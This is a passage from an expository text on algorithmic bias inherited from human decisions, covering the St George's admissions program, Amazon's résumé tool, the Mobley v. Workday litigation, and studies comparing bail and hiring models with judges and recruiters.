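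The task also made bad suggestions unusually easy to notice, because the screen showed the values of both the participant's solution and the model's. Even so, participants sometimes submitted the worse one. In a separate test without suggestions, bonuses for better answers had no detectable effect. A recruiter has no such display and would find it harder to notice a bad suggestion.

The experiment involved no decisions about groups of people, and Sühr and colleagues leave fairness to future work, but their framework suggests how a penalty against one group would change over repeated retraining. Suppose that reviewers working without a model take 3.8 points off applicants from group B, as the panel in the earlier example did. When they see a model's score, they move it halfway towards the score they would have given. If the first model has no penalty, its reviewers add one of 1.9 points, which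 the second model copies. The penalty then rises to 2.85 points, 3.3 points and so on towards 3.8. If the first model instead takes 10 points off group B, the penalty falls towards 3.8. Under these assumptions, repeated retraining gradually replaces the first model's bias with the reviewers' own.

How quickly that happens depends on how willing people are to overrule the model. Beck, Eckman and colleagues studied this in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where 2,784 people checked an AI system's readings of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. When participants had to supply the right figure after marking a reading as wrong, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong readings. People sceptical of AI caught more errors. Bonuses again had no consistent effect.

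Beck and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people who label data on their own tend to make random errors, whereas people who correct a machine's suggestions tend to make more systematic ones. They did not train a new model on their own results. When a model outperforms the judge it imitates, it does so mostly by removing the judge's random errors. But if staff start to repeat the model's mistakes, the next model trained on their decisions will learn those mistakes. To measure this, an organisation would have to keep some decisions that its staff made without seeing the model's answer.

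## Case reports from admissions and hiring

The laboratory studies mostly left out bias against groups. Investigators, reporters and courts have looked for it in real organisations. One of the oldest cases has the clearest findings.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1980s St George's received about 12 applications a year for each of its 150 places, and staff had to decide from the forms whom to interview. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal, recount that a member of staff, Dr Franglen, wrote a computer program to reduce this work and remove inconsistencies in how the admissions staff did it. Franglen analysed how they made their choices and modified the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. That is a much closer match than Goldberg's typical model of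 a psychologist, which reached 77%. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

Franglen seems to have adjusted the program by hand, without a training procedure to search for the best weights. But revising a formula until it agrees with past decisions is still imitation, and the panel's gradings served as the labels.

The national application form didn't ask about race, so the program at St George's inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. It used race and the other details on the form to calculate the score that decided who got an interview. Women and people from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. The inference from surname to race was written into the program, whereas a modern model can pick up a proxy such as a surname without anyone intending it.

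As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. These 60 were only 3% of applicants, but they would have filled roughly one in eight interview slots, because the school interviewed only about a quarter of applicants. About 70% of interviewees received an offer, so if the 60 had done as well at interview as everybody else, the bias deprived them of about 42 offers a year.

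Comparing the program's decisions with the panel's could not have exposed this bias. Suppose the panel had been turning away the same 60 people, and a second program copied the panel's decisions exactly, except that it interviewed those 60 and turned down 60 others to make room. It would have matched the panel on only 94% of the 2,000 applicants, so it would have looked like the worse copy.

Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program only reproduced the bias already in the panel's choices and added none of its own. In theory it should have made the bias slightly worse, because a program is more consistent than a panel. But its scores had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.95 with the panel's, so there was little inconsistency left to remove. If everything the program failed to reproduce was noise, the gap between the groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations, would have grown by only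 5% to 11%. The editorial's description is therefore about right, as far as anyone can tell without the interview rates from before and after the program was introduced.

The editorial rejects one possible defence of the panel's penalty at St George's, that it was a crude guide to language ability because some doctors from overseas don't speak English well enough to practise. Its reason is that the program dealt only with applicants who used the national form, and they would all have had a good command of English.

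### The investigation and its remedies

In December 1986 two senior lecturers at St George's, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race discrimination law. The program's operator had already told a superior about the bias, but nobody had acted. The Commission criticised the school's staff because many did not know what the program contained and those who did had failed to report the bias.

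In findings published in February 1988, the Commission concluded that St George's had directly discriminated on racial grounds, in breach of the Race Relations Act 1976. It could have served the school with a formal notice to stop discriminating but decided not to. The school had cooperated fully and was trying to contact people who might have suffered. It had offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected, though 60 a year may have been denied an interview.

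The Commission also recommended that other schools make everyone involved in selection responsible for finding out what a program contains, give no one person sole charge of any stage, and train staff about the risk of discrimination. It recommended that the national form ask applicants their racial origin, which Lowry and Macpherson found ironic but necessary.

### Why the school's totals were reassuring

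St George's had a better record on race than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had names that didn't sound European, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Someone who judged the schools by these percentages would have investigated Westminster first.

The figures come from Collier and Burke's count of the students who took final examinations at 11 London schools between 1982 and 1984. A medical degree takes at least five years, so the schools had selected most of these students in the 1970s. The 12% therefore shows almost nothing about what the program did after it took over.

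Even a total from the right years would have been hard to interpret, because it depends on who applies. In this invented example, two schools each have 1,800 applicants and 150 places.

| | First school | Second school |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with non-European names | 360 | 90 |
| Places they receive | 18 (12% of places) | 8 (5% of places) |
| Their chance of a place | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Other applicants' chance of a place | 9.2% | 8.3% |

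The first school has more than twice as many minority students as the second, but it accepts minority applicants at just over half the rate of other applicants. The second school accepts them slightly more often than other applicants. At the time, nobody could routinely make this comparison for real schools because the application form didn't record race.

Chris McManus and Peter Richards followed 1,300 people who applied to medical school in 1981 and sorted them by surname. British applicants with non-European surnames were less likely to get a place, and neither their academic results nor late applications explained the difference. Assessors had more often judged them unsuitable on non-academic grounds, both from their forms and at interview. The bias was therefore probably not limited to St George's. Lowry and Macpherson thought the school's relatively good record "more worrying than reassuring",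 because other schools might be worse.

### Amazon's résumé tool

Amazon's attempt to automate recruitment is better known than the St George's case but much less well documented. Most accounts trace back to one article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, which Jeffrey Dastin wrote for Reuters in October 2018. Dastin relied on five unnamed people familiar with the project.

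According to the article, a team at Amazon began in 2014 to build programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The programs marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", for example in the name of a club, and also marked down graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to ignore those terms but could not be sure they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. It had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

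Reuters's sources said that Amazon's recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Nothing in the article shows that any particular woman lost a job because of the tool, though people often cite the case as one in which women lost jobs because an algorithm had learned from biased hiring decisions. Bias may not have been the only reason Amazon dropped the project, since the programs also often recommended unqualified people.

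The article describes models that learned from patterns in ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men. It does not specify whether the models were predicting who got an interview, who got a job or who did well afterwards, or simply comparing new applicants with old ones.

A model can be trained on data with few women and still not mark women down. Suppose 1,000 men and 100 women apply, and the company hires 10% of each. A model trained to predict who gets hired will learn no penalty, because men and women had the same chance. A model that scores résumés by how closely they resemble those of the people hired may well learn one, because 100 of the 110 successful résumés came from men and the word "women's" hardly appears in them. That model would be biased even though the recruiters had been fair. The first model would inherit a penalty only if the company had hired women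 at a lower rate than equally good men, say 5% against 10%.

The Amazon case is decent evidence that software for rating résumés can become biased against women, and that its builders can notice the bias. The software may have copied the prejudices of Amazon's recruiters, but the case is only weak evidence of that.

### Mobley v. Workday

The Amazon story reappears in a lawsuit against Workday, a Californian company whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. The best sources on the case are the judge's orders, beginning with the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide only whether they state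 a plausible claim, so the order contains no findings about how the software behaves.

Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and been rejected every time, though he met the requirements. One was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing much the same work as a contractor. He sent another application at 12:55 one morning and received a rejection at 1:50. He had not stated his race or age, but his résumé included a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically black college for men, and he argues that software could infer both from the degree.

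Judge Rita Lin held that the number and timing of the plaintiff's rejections, and the allegations about biased training data, made it plausible that Workday's software was screening him out for something other than his qualifications. She also gave some weight to published research on biased algorithms and to Amazon's abandoned tool. The complaint says that tool had a disparate impact on female candidates, which is a stronger claim than Reuters made.

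The rejections are weak evidence that the software is biased. An email at 1:50 in the morning suggests an automatic decision, but an employer's own rule, such as a required certificate, could have produced it. If each application had a 5% chance of getting through, about 1 applicant in 170 would be rejected 100 times in a row, but with a 2% chance, about 1 in 8 would be. Workday has since argued that Mobley and the plaintiffs who joined him did get some interviews or job offers through its platform, and did not meet the minimum requirements for some of the jobs. Settling whether the software is biased requires comparing how it treats large numbers of older and younger applicants, or Black and white ones.

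### The rulings up to December 2026

Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but allowed him to try again. In July 2024 she let him continue with claims that the software had an unjustified effect on applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled, and dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

Workday mainly argued that it only sells software, while federal job discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies. Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency, because it doesn't find candidates for employers. But the law counts an employer's agents as employers, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had handed it the job of rejecting applicants. Lin contrasted this with an employer who uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40. The company that sold the spreadsheet is not the employer's agent,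 because it takes no part in the decision. She wrote that treating software differently from a person when it does take part "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. Workday objected that customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that time, and that hundreds of millions of people might join. Lin replied that the alleged size of a wrong is no reason not to tell people about it. The certification was provisional and meant only that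 the court would notify possible members. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that Lin extended the certification in July 2025 to tools from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought, and approved a plan for sending the notices in December.

By 2026 the case had several named plaintiffs and had grown to include sex discrimination and claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood summarise an order of 22 June in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Lin let the Californian claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She also let one plaintiff argue that the software can screen out people with health problems by using proxies such as medical leave. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives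 employment gaps as another example. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up this group and to refuse permission for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. If Lin breaks up the group, its members would have to sue individually. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027.

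After nearly four years, the court has ruled on who can sue and under which laws, but has not yet decided whether the software discriminates.

| Issue | What the plaintiffs allege | Workday's answer | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday's role | Employers delegate the rejection of applicants to its software | It is a vendor and makes no hiring decisions | Plausible enough to proceed |
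| Effect on applicants | The software puts older, Black, female and disabled people at a disadvantage | Its tests confirm that the tools do not harm protected groups | Undecided |
| Training | The training data are biased | Its technology looks only at job qualifications | Undecided |
| Intent | Workday knew about the effects | It denies discriminating | Dismissed in 2024, unless new evidence emerges |

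### How Workday trained its software

Mobley makes two allegations about training, both concerning a feature called the Workday Assessment Connector. The first is that when an employer turns down people from some group, the software detects this and recommends fewer of them, so it would be continuously imitating the employer's decisions. The second is that the algorithms learn only from a company's current employees and so build "a homogenous workforce". Somebody already selected these employees, so a system that looks for applicants who resemble them could reproduce the make-up of the workforce even without learning from any rejections, like the second model in the Amazon example.

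Workday's lawyers told the court in 2025 that the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI. They offered no evidence for this at the time, and Judge Lin put off deciding whether it was true.

The two sides disagree less about how another feature, Candidate Skills Match, basically works. It extracts the skills mentioned in a job advert and in an application, works out how well they match and reports the result to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can switch it off. A tool like this needn't learn from hiring decisions. If Workday trained it only to recognise when two phrases mean the same skill, it wouldn't inherit recruiters' preferences, but it might still disadvantage older applicants, for instance if they describe their skills in terms that newer adverts don't use. The orders do not establish what data or labels Workday used.

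Two more features, Spotlight and Fetch, came from HiredScore. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday now emphasises that two companies built the three tools and trained them on different data. Workday uses this to argue that the applicants do not have a common complaint. If it is right, there may be no single answer to whether "Workday's AI" inherited a bias, because one tool could have inherited one and another not.

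Workday says its technology considers "only job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". Even if that is true, the technology could still inherit bias, because qualifications can be proxies for those traits. For example, Mobley's degree from Morehouse is a qualification that also reveals his race.

Workday tests its tools for bias, but the results are secret. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, Maatman and colleagues describe a ruling of 29 May 2026 by a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler. She held that attorney-client privilege covered the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Their law firm advises other companies to organise their own bias tests in the same way. A company that does so can still find and fix bias, but outsiders will have trouble learning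 what the company knew.

Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Some customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. But she ordered Workday to produce government reports about its own workforce, because it uses the same tools in its own hiring.

### How discrimination law treats a faithful copy

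Under both British and American law, an organisation accused of using a biased system cannot fully defend itself by saying that the system only does what its staff always did. The legal reasons differ between the two countries.

The Commission for Racial Equality treated the St George's program as direct discrimination because it gave applicants lower scores on account of their race. The program had copied this bias from the panel and inferred race from names, but neither fact made its use of race lawful.

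American law distinguishes intentional discrimination from disparate impact, which is harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral. Most inherited bias can be challenged only as disparate impact, because a company that copies its old decisions without meaning to discriminate will usually not meet the legal test for intent. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination against Workday, relying on earlier rulings that knowing about a harmful effect is not the same as intending it.

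In such a case, as the law review article *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* explains, the applicant must first identify a specific practice that has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job, and Barocas and Selbst warned that a biased model may pass this stage.

There may also be cases where neither the vendor of a hiring tool nor the employer using it is liable for discrimination. At a hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that knows its tool rejects everyone from historically black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that if vendors could not be liable as agents, it seemed that nobody would be. A similar gap is possible with disparate impact when a model imitates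 past decisions, because the employer may blame the vendor's model while the vendor blames the employer's decisions. Workday has indicated that it may argue any disparity comes from its customers' preferences. Employers might instead blame the AI, but according to Mills, a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars them from using it as a defence against discrimination claims.

Disparate impact is itself in dispute. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact law a low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024, but Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before the order, the agency had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI. Individuals can still sue because an executive order can't repeal a statute, but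 they will have less help from the government.

The dispute in the Workday case has been about age. Federal appeals courts covering Illinois and Florida, among other states, have held that only existing employees, not applicants, can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law. Workday asked Lin to take the same view. According to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, it argued that Congress had considered an amendment to cover applicants but had not passed it, and that courts no longer have to defer to the EEOC's reading of the law. Lin rejected the argument in March 2026. Bussing points out that courts can still follow an agency's reading when they think it is right. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately. A higher court could still reverse her later, which would remove the legal basis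 for the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined.

The European Union's AI Act regulates such systems without waiting for lawsuits. It classes software for recruitment and for admission to education as high-risk. Developers will have to examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. They will also have to consider what the data are supposed to measure, which ought to include whether a label records merit or only a past decision. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. That July, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Recruitment and admissions software falls under the earlier date. Until then, European discrimination law still applies, but applicants who suspect a system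 is biased won't have the documentation that the Act will require.

### How such cases come to light

The St George's case shows that an organisation can build a past bias into a program and run it for years. The bias could escape notice because the program agreed closely with the panel, the school's totals looked good, and most of the staff never asked what the program contained. Investigators could prove the discrimination partly because they had a program to examine. When a panel makes the same choices by hand, as panels at other schools may have been doing, investigators have to infer the discrimination from statistics.

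These cases don't show how often this happens, because cases become public by chance. The St George's case came out because two lecturers reported their own employer, and the Amazon case because five people talked to a reporter. Applicants would struggle to start a case because they see only their own rejection. They also often don't know that software was involved, which Claims Journal gives as one reason there has been so little litigation. Surveys suggest that more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring.

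Public cases of biased hiring and admissions systems have a selective labels problem, because outsiders learn whether a system is biased only when someone chooses to look, and people look where they suspect bias. A handful of such cases can't establish whether most hiring systems are biased or very few are. The published cases also probably over-represent crude mechanisms, since an explicit rule about surnames is easier to prove than a slight penalty spread across hundreds of features.

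Estimating how often such bias occurs would require a sample of systems that were not chosen because someone suspected them, with each system's decisions broken down by group. Statistical audits of hiring software attempt part of this, but they depend on access to data, which the plaintiffs in Mobley v. Workday have had difficulty getting even with a court's help.

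## Outcome-trained models compared with judges and recruiters

Some courts and large employers keep enough records to test whether a model trained on outcomes would have made better decisions than their judges or recruiters. The main obstacle is that the records contain no outcomes for the defendants judges detained or the applicants recruiters rejected, a problem known as selective labels. Economists have developed partial solutions, first for bail and later for hiring.

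### The New York bail study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied 758,027 defendants who had pretrial release hearings in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law requires judges to consider only whether the defendant will return to court, so the researchers trained their model to predict failure to appear. It used the current charge, the criminal record (including earlier missed court dates) and age, but not race, ethnicity or sex.

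The judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. The model, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, learned only from released defendants. On new cases, it predicted a 62.6% chance of failing to appear for the 1% of defendants it ranked riskiest. Judges released nearly half of these people, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

The researchers then simulated a court that ranks every defendant by predicted risk and jails the riskiest. Chilton, in *Judges as Referees*, quotes the published result that crime would fall by up to 24.7% at the same jailing rate, or jailing would fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" is misleading here because in the New York results it means failing to appear in court.

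| Who decides | Jailed before trial | Released and fail to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 264 | 113 |
| Model, jailing the same number | 264 | 85 |
| Model, with the same number failing to appear | 154 | 113 |

The judges already had the score from a six-item checklist, so the model was being compared with judges who had some statistical help. Kleinberg and colleagues also repeated the analysis on 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large US counties. The possible gains were smaller, at 18.8% less crime or 24.5% fewer people in jail. The label in that analysis included rearrest, so it has the problems of using arrests to measure crime.

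### Comparing lenient and strict judges

These simulations require an estimate of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded features. This assumption would be wrong if, for example, judges jailed young men with gang tattoos, and the tattoos predicted trouble but weren't in the data.

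The researchers therefore made a second comparison that doesn't need this guess. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The records show what everyone released by the most lenient fifth of judges went on to do. From this group, the researchers used the model to choose people to jail, starting with those at highest predicted risk, until the total jailed matched that of stricter judges. They then compared how many of the people still released failed to appear in court with how many failed to appear under the stricter judges.

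The stricter judges jailed 13.0 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient ones, and failures to appear were 18.7% lower. Using the model to choose whom to jail could have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 6.3 points. With an increase of 13.0 points, the reduction would have been 32.9%. The stricter judges were therefore often jailing the wrong people, rather than just applying the same ranking with a lower threshold.

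This comparison would be unfair if the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting whom to jail, since the model would benefit from their skill. To check, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on the people these judges released and used it to predict the risk of people released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had been screening out hidden risks, the predictions would have been too low, but they were close to the actual outcomes.

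The second comparison covers only extra jailing. A court that adopted the model would also release people whom judges now jail. The researchers calculated a worst case for these people, in which everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have failed to appear. In that case, the model would keep 58.3% of its reduction in failures to appear and 44.2% of its reduction in jailing, which lowers the headline figures to about 14% and 19%. It seems safe to conclude that the model ranked defendants better than the judges did, but the size of the gain is much less certain.

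### Racial disparities in the bail study

Black and Hispanic people made up 82% of the defendants and 88.9% of those the judges jailed. With the model deciding, they made up 90.1% of those jailed, and the difference from the judges' figure could be due to chance. Leaving race out of the model's features did not remove the disparity, but the model did not clearly increase it.

Kleinberg and colleagues then changed how the court would use the predictions. One version ranked defendants separately within each racial group and stopped jailing Black and Hispanic defendants once it had jailed as many from each group as the judges had. It kept almost all of the reduction in failures to appear. Another version capped each minority group's share of the jail population at its share of defendants, and the model still did better than the judges. Both versions require the court to know each defendant's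 race when it decides, even though the prediction ignores race.

The racial make-up of a jail is a limited test of fairness because it doesn't show whether a Black and a white defendant who would both return to court have the same chance of release. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) developed ways to measure discrimination by bail algorithms even though outcomes are missing for detained defendants. The constraints also don't correct any bias in the label.

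### A model of the judges themselves

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model on the judges' decisions, using the same features. Like Goldberg's models of psychologists, this "predicted judge" outperformed the people it imitated. Judges in the second most lenient fifth jailed a share of defendants 6.6 percentage points higher than judges in the most lenient fifth, and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear. Jailing the same number of people in order of the predicted judge's ranking would have cut failures to appear by 13.4%.

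Averaging across many judges might have explained this, so the researchers trained separate models on the decisions of individual judges who had heard at least 5,000 cases. These models also did better than actual judges. What the judges noticed in court that wasn't in the file, such as a defendant's demeanour, seems on the whole to have made their decisions worse. The judges were least consistent about the highest-risk defendants, treating some as dangerous and others with similar predicted risk as safe.

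The model trained to imitate judges achieved roughly half the gain of the model trained on outcomes. This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two methods on the same cases. It suggests that removing noise from the judges' decisions helps a lot, but that the judges also gave the recorded facts the wrong weights. The comparison measures failures to appear, so it doesn't show whether the imitating model also inherited a racial bias.

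### Whether judges have other aims

A model that predicts one outcome better than judges do may not make better decisions, because judges may also have other aims. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem "omitted payoff bias" and chose to study bail decisions partly because the law gives judges a narrow task there. A sentencing judge also has to consider deterrence, retribution and remorse, so better predictions of reoffending wouldn't show that a model passes better sentences.

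Bail judges may still consider risks such as violence, not just failure to appear, the only risk they are legally supposed to consider. But at the judges' own release rate, a model trained on failure to appear also reduced rearrests by 11.1% and rearrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. A model trained on those three crimes reduced rearrests for them by 57.3% and still did better than the judges on failures to appear. The researchers also checked whether full jails had forced judges to release people they considered dangerous, and found that requiring the model to keep to the city's release rate in each three-month period made little difference.

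Judges might also want to spare people who have jobs or children, neither of which the data recorded. Kleinberg and colleagues tested for such hidden aims indirectly, using a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia in which half of 16 judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on statistical predictions. Those judges changed their decisions to follow the guidelines more closely. The researchers argue that the judges would have ignored the advice if they had already been balancing all their aims correctly.

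Later evidence weakens this argument. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50% in borderline cases. Albright argues that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a defendant they release commits a violent crime. Judges may therefore follow advice to protect their reputations, even if they learn nothing from it.

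Chilton presents the objection through a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac of judges in Virginia who received risk scores when sentencing. The judges gave young defendants lighter sentences despite their high risk of reoffending, apparently on purpose. Chilton compares such judges to basketball referees, who may call a game differently when the stakes are high, rather than to baseball umpires, who just call balls and strikes. The Virginia judges were sentencing, not setting bail, so their behaviour doesn't contradict the bail results. But a bail judge could feel the same sympathy for the young, and the New York model used age as a feature. The tests make it hard to believe that the bail judges ranked defendants poorly because of concern about other crimes, but mercy remains a possible explanation.

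Ashesh Rambachan makes a more limited claim in a later study of New York bail decisions. He estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

### Judges who override an algorithm

The bail simulations assume that the court always follows the model, but real courts usually let the judge decide. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large city on the US east coast where judges see a risk score and a recommendation but often override them. It examines whether these overrides prevent misconduct, meaning failures to appear and new arrests.

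A judge may override the algorithm just because they prefer to jail more people, or fewer. To set such preferences aside, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they compared those decisions with releasing the 70% who had the lowest risk scores.

Some of that 70% were in jail, so the researchers had to compare judges to estimate how those defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct from 10% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it from 11%. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everybody gives an estimate of 12% for the whole group. The method depends on extending the trend correctly, but the researchers got similar results when they extended it in other ways.

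On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but they resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, so a court would have difficulty finding them without studying their records.

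Angelova and colleagues also trained models to predict the judges' release decisions from the recorded information. The less skilled judges did worse than the model of their decisions, as in New York, but the most skilled judges did better than theirs. The most skilled judges evidently knew something useful that wasn't in the file, and a model imitating their decisions would lose that information. In a survey, these judges gave more importance to mental health, drug problems and money, while the less skilled judges gave more importance to demographic factors, including race. The less skilled judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after learning that a different defendant had committed a violent crime while on release.

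*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022), an earlier version of the study, found that overrides by the judges with worse predictions widened the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who would have behaved equally well. These judges were therefore not trading accuracy for racial fairness. Overrides by the most skilled judges generally narrowed the gap but did not close it. Letting people overrule a model can thus increase or reduce bias, depending on who they are.

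### Cowgill's résumé-screening experiment

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment at a large company that let a model make some of the choices about which applicants for software engineering jobs to interview. The company had trained the model on past applicants to predict who would pass its interviews, so the label was the result of the interview rather than the screener's decision to grant one. The model overrode experienced screeners' decisions at random, so some people got interviews that the screeners would have refused them.

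Candidates selected only by the model did better than those selected by both the model and the screeners. They were 14% more likely to pass the interview and receive an offer, and 18% more likely to accept one. Those who joined were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The interviews were double-blind, so the interviewers' opinions of the algorithm could not have affected the result.

Using the model also led the company to hire more women, more people from racial minorities, and more people without referrals, prior experience or degrees from elite colleges. These hires did particularly well on soft skills such as leadership, which many people expect human screeners to judge better than software. The model's candidates were also 12% less likely to show signs of a competing offer when they negotiated pay, which suggests other employers had overlooked them too.

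The company interviewed these people and employed some of them, so Cowgill could observe how they did. The experiment can't show whether the approach would work in other jobs or at firms with different records. Interview results are also judgements by employees, though the productivity figures suggest that the interviewers weren't simply repeating a shared prejudice in the model's favour.

### Inconsistent recruiters as accidental experiments

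According to Cowgill, a model trained on records of biased screening can help the people the screeners neglected because the screeners were also inconsistent. On some days they interviewed people they would normally have rejected, and the results showed how good those people were.

In Cowgill's mathematical model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses between two candidates and interviews one. Suppose one type of candidate has a 60% chance of passing and the other 30%, but the recruiter is biased towards the weaker type. The label is 1 if a candidate passes the interview and 0 otherwise, including when the recruiter never interviewed them. The earlier theory section showed that this kind of label can inherit bias. Whether it does in this model depends on how often the recruiter interviews the stronger type despite the bias.

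| How often the recruiter picks the stronger type | Average label, stronger type | Average label, weaker type | Choice of a model trained on this label | Choice of a model trained on the recruiter's picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the time | 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15 | 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225 | Always the weaker type | Always the weaker type |
| 40% of the time | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 | 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18 | Always the stronger type | Always the weaker type |

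With a fairly consistent recruiter, the outcome-trained model makes the bias worse, cutting the stronger type's share of interviews from a quarter to none. With a less consistent recruiter, the model corrects the bias completely. The last column shows that inconsistency doesn't help a model that imitates the recruiter, because the recruiter's picks contain no information about who passed.

In this example, the model favours the stronger type only if the recruiter picks that type more than one third of the time. If the chances of passing were 40% and 30%, the threshold would be 43%. Large mistakes are therefore easier to correct than small ones. Cowgill also warns that labels from experts may preserve more bias, because experts tend to be more consistent. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (2019), an earlier version of the theory, Cowgill advises regulators to look for settings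 where decisions are highly biased but not very noisy.

The theory assumes that the recruiter's departures from habit are unrelated to candidates' quality. If the recruiter made exceptions only for outstanding people from the neglected group, the result could be bias reversal. Under Cowgill's assumption, a simpler remedy is to train the model only on people who had interviews. It would learn the correct 60% and 30% once there were enough of both types.

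The experiment provides some support for the theory, because the model's advantage was greatest among candidates whom screeners usually rejected but treated inconsistently. However, Cowgill randomised who made the decision, not how consistent past screeners had been, so something else about these candidates could explain the pattern.

Two of Cowgill's results show how people can misjudge such models when inspecting them. Noisy decisions are hard to predict, so a model may fit past records worst where it could reduce bias most, and a builder who keeps only models that fit well would reject it. Reading the model's weights can also mislead. A model that takes two points off applicants without experience looks biased against them, but it would help them if recruiters had been taking off five.

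### Hiring as Exploration

An employer can deliberately interview people from backgrounds it knows little about, rather than wait for inconsistent recruiters to select some of them. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested this idea on 88,666 applications for analytical jobs at a large American company between 2016 and 2019. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about one in ten interviews led to a hire.

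Li and colleagues compared two models, both trained only on interviewed applicants. Each model learned to predict whether an applicant would be hired, meaning that the company made an offer and the applicant accepted it. The researchers rejected the two common alternatives, predicting the recruiter's decision and counting everyone without an interview as a failure, partly because of Rambachan and Roth's results on those labels.

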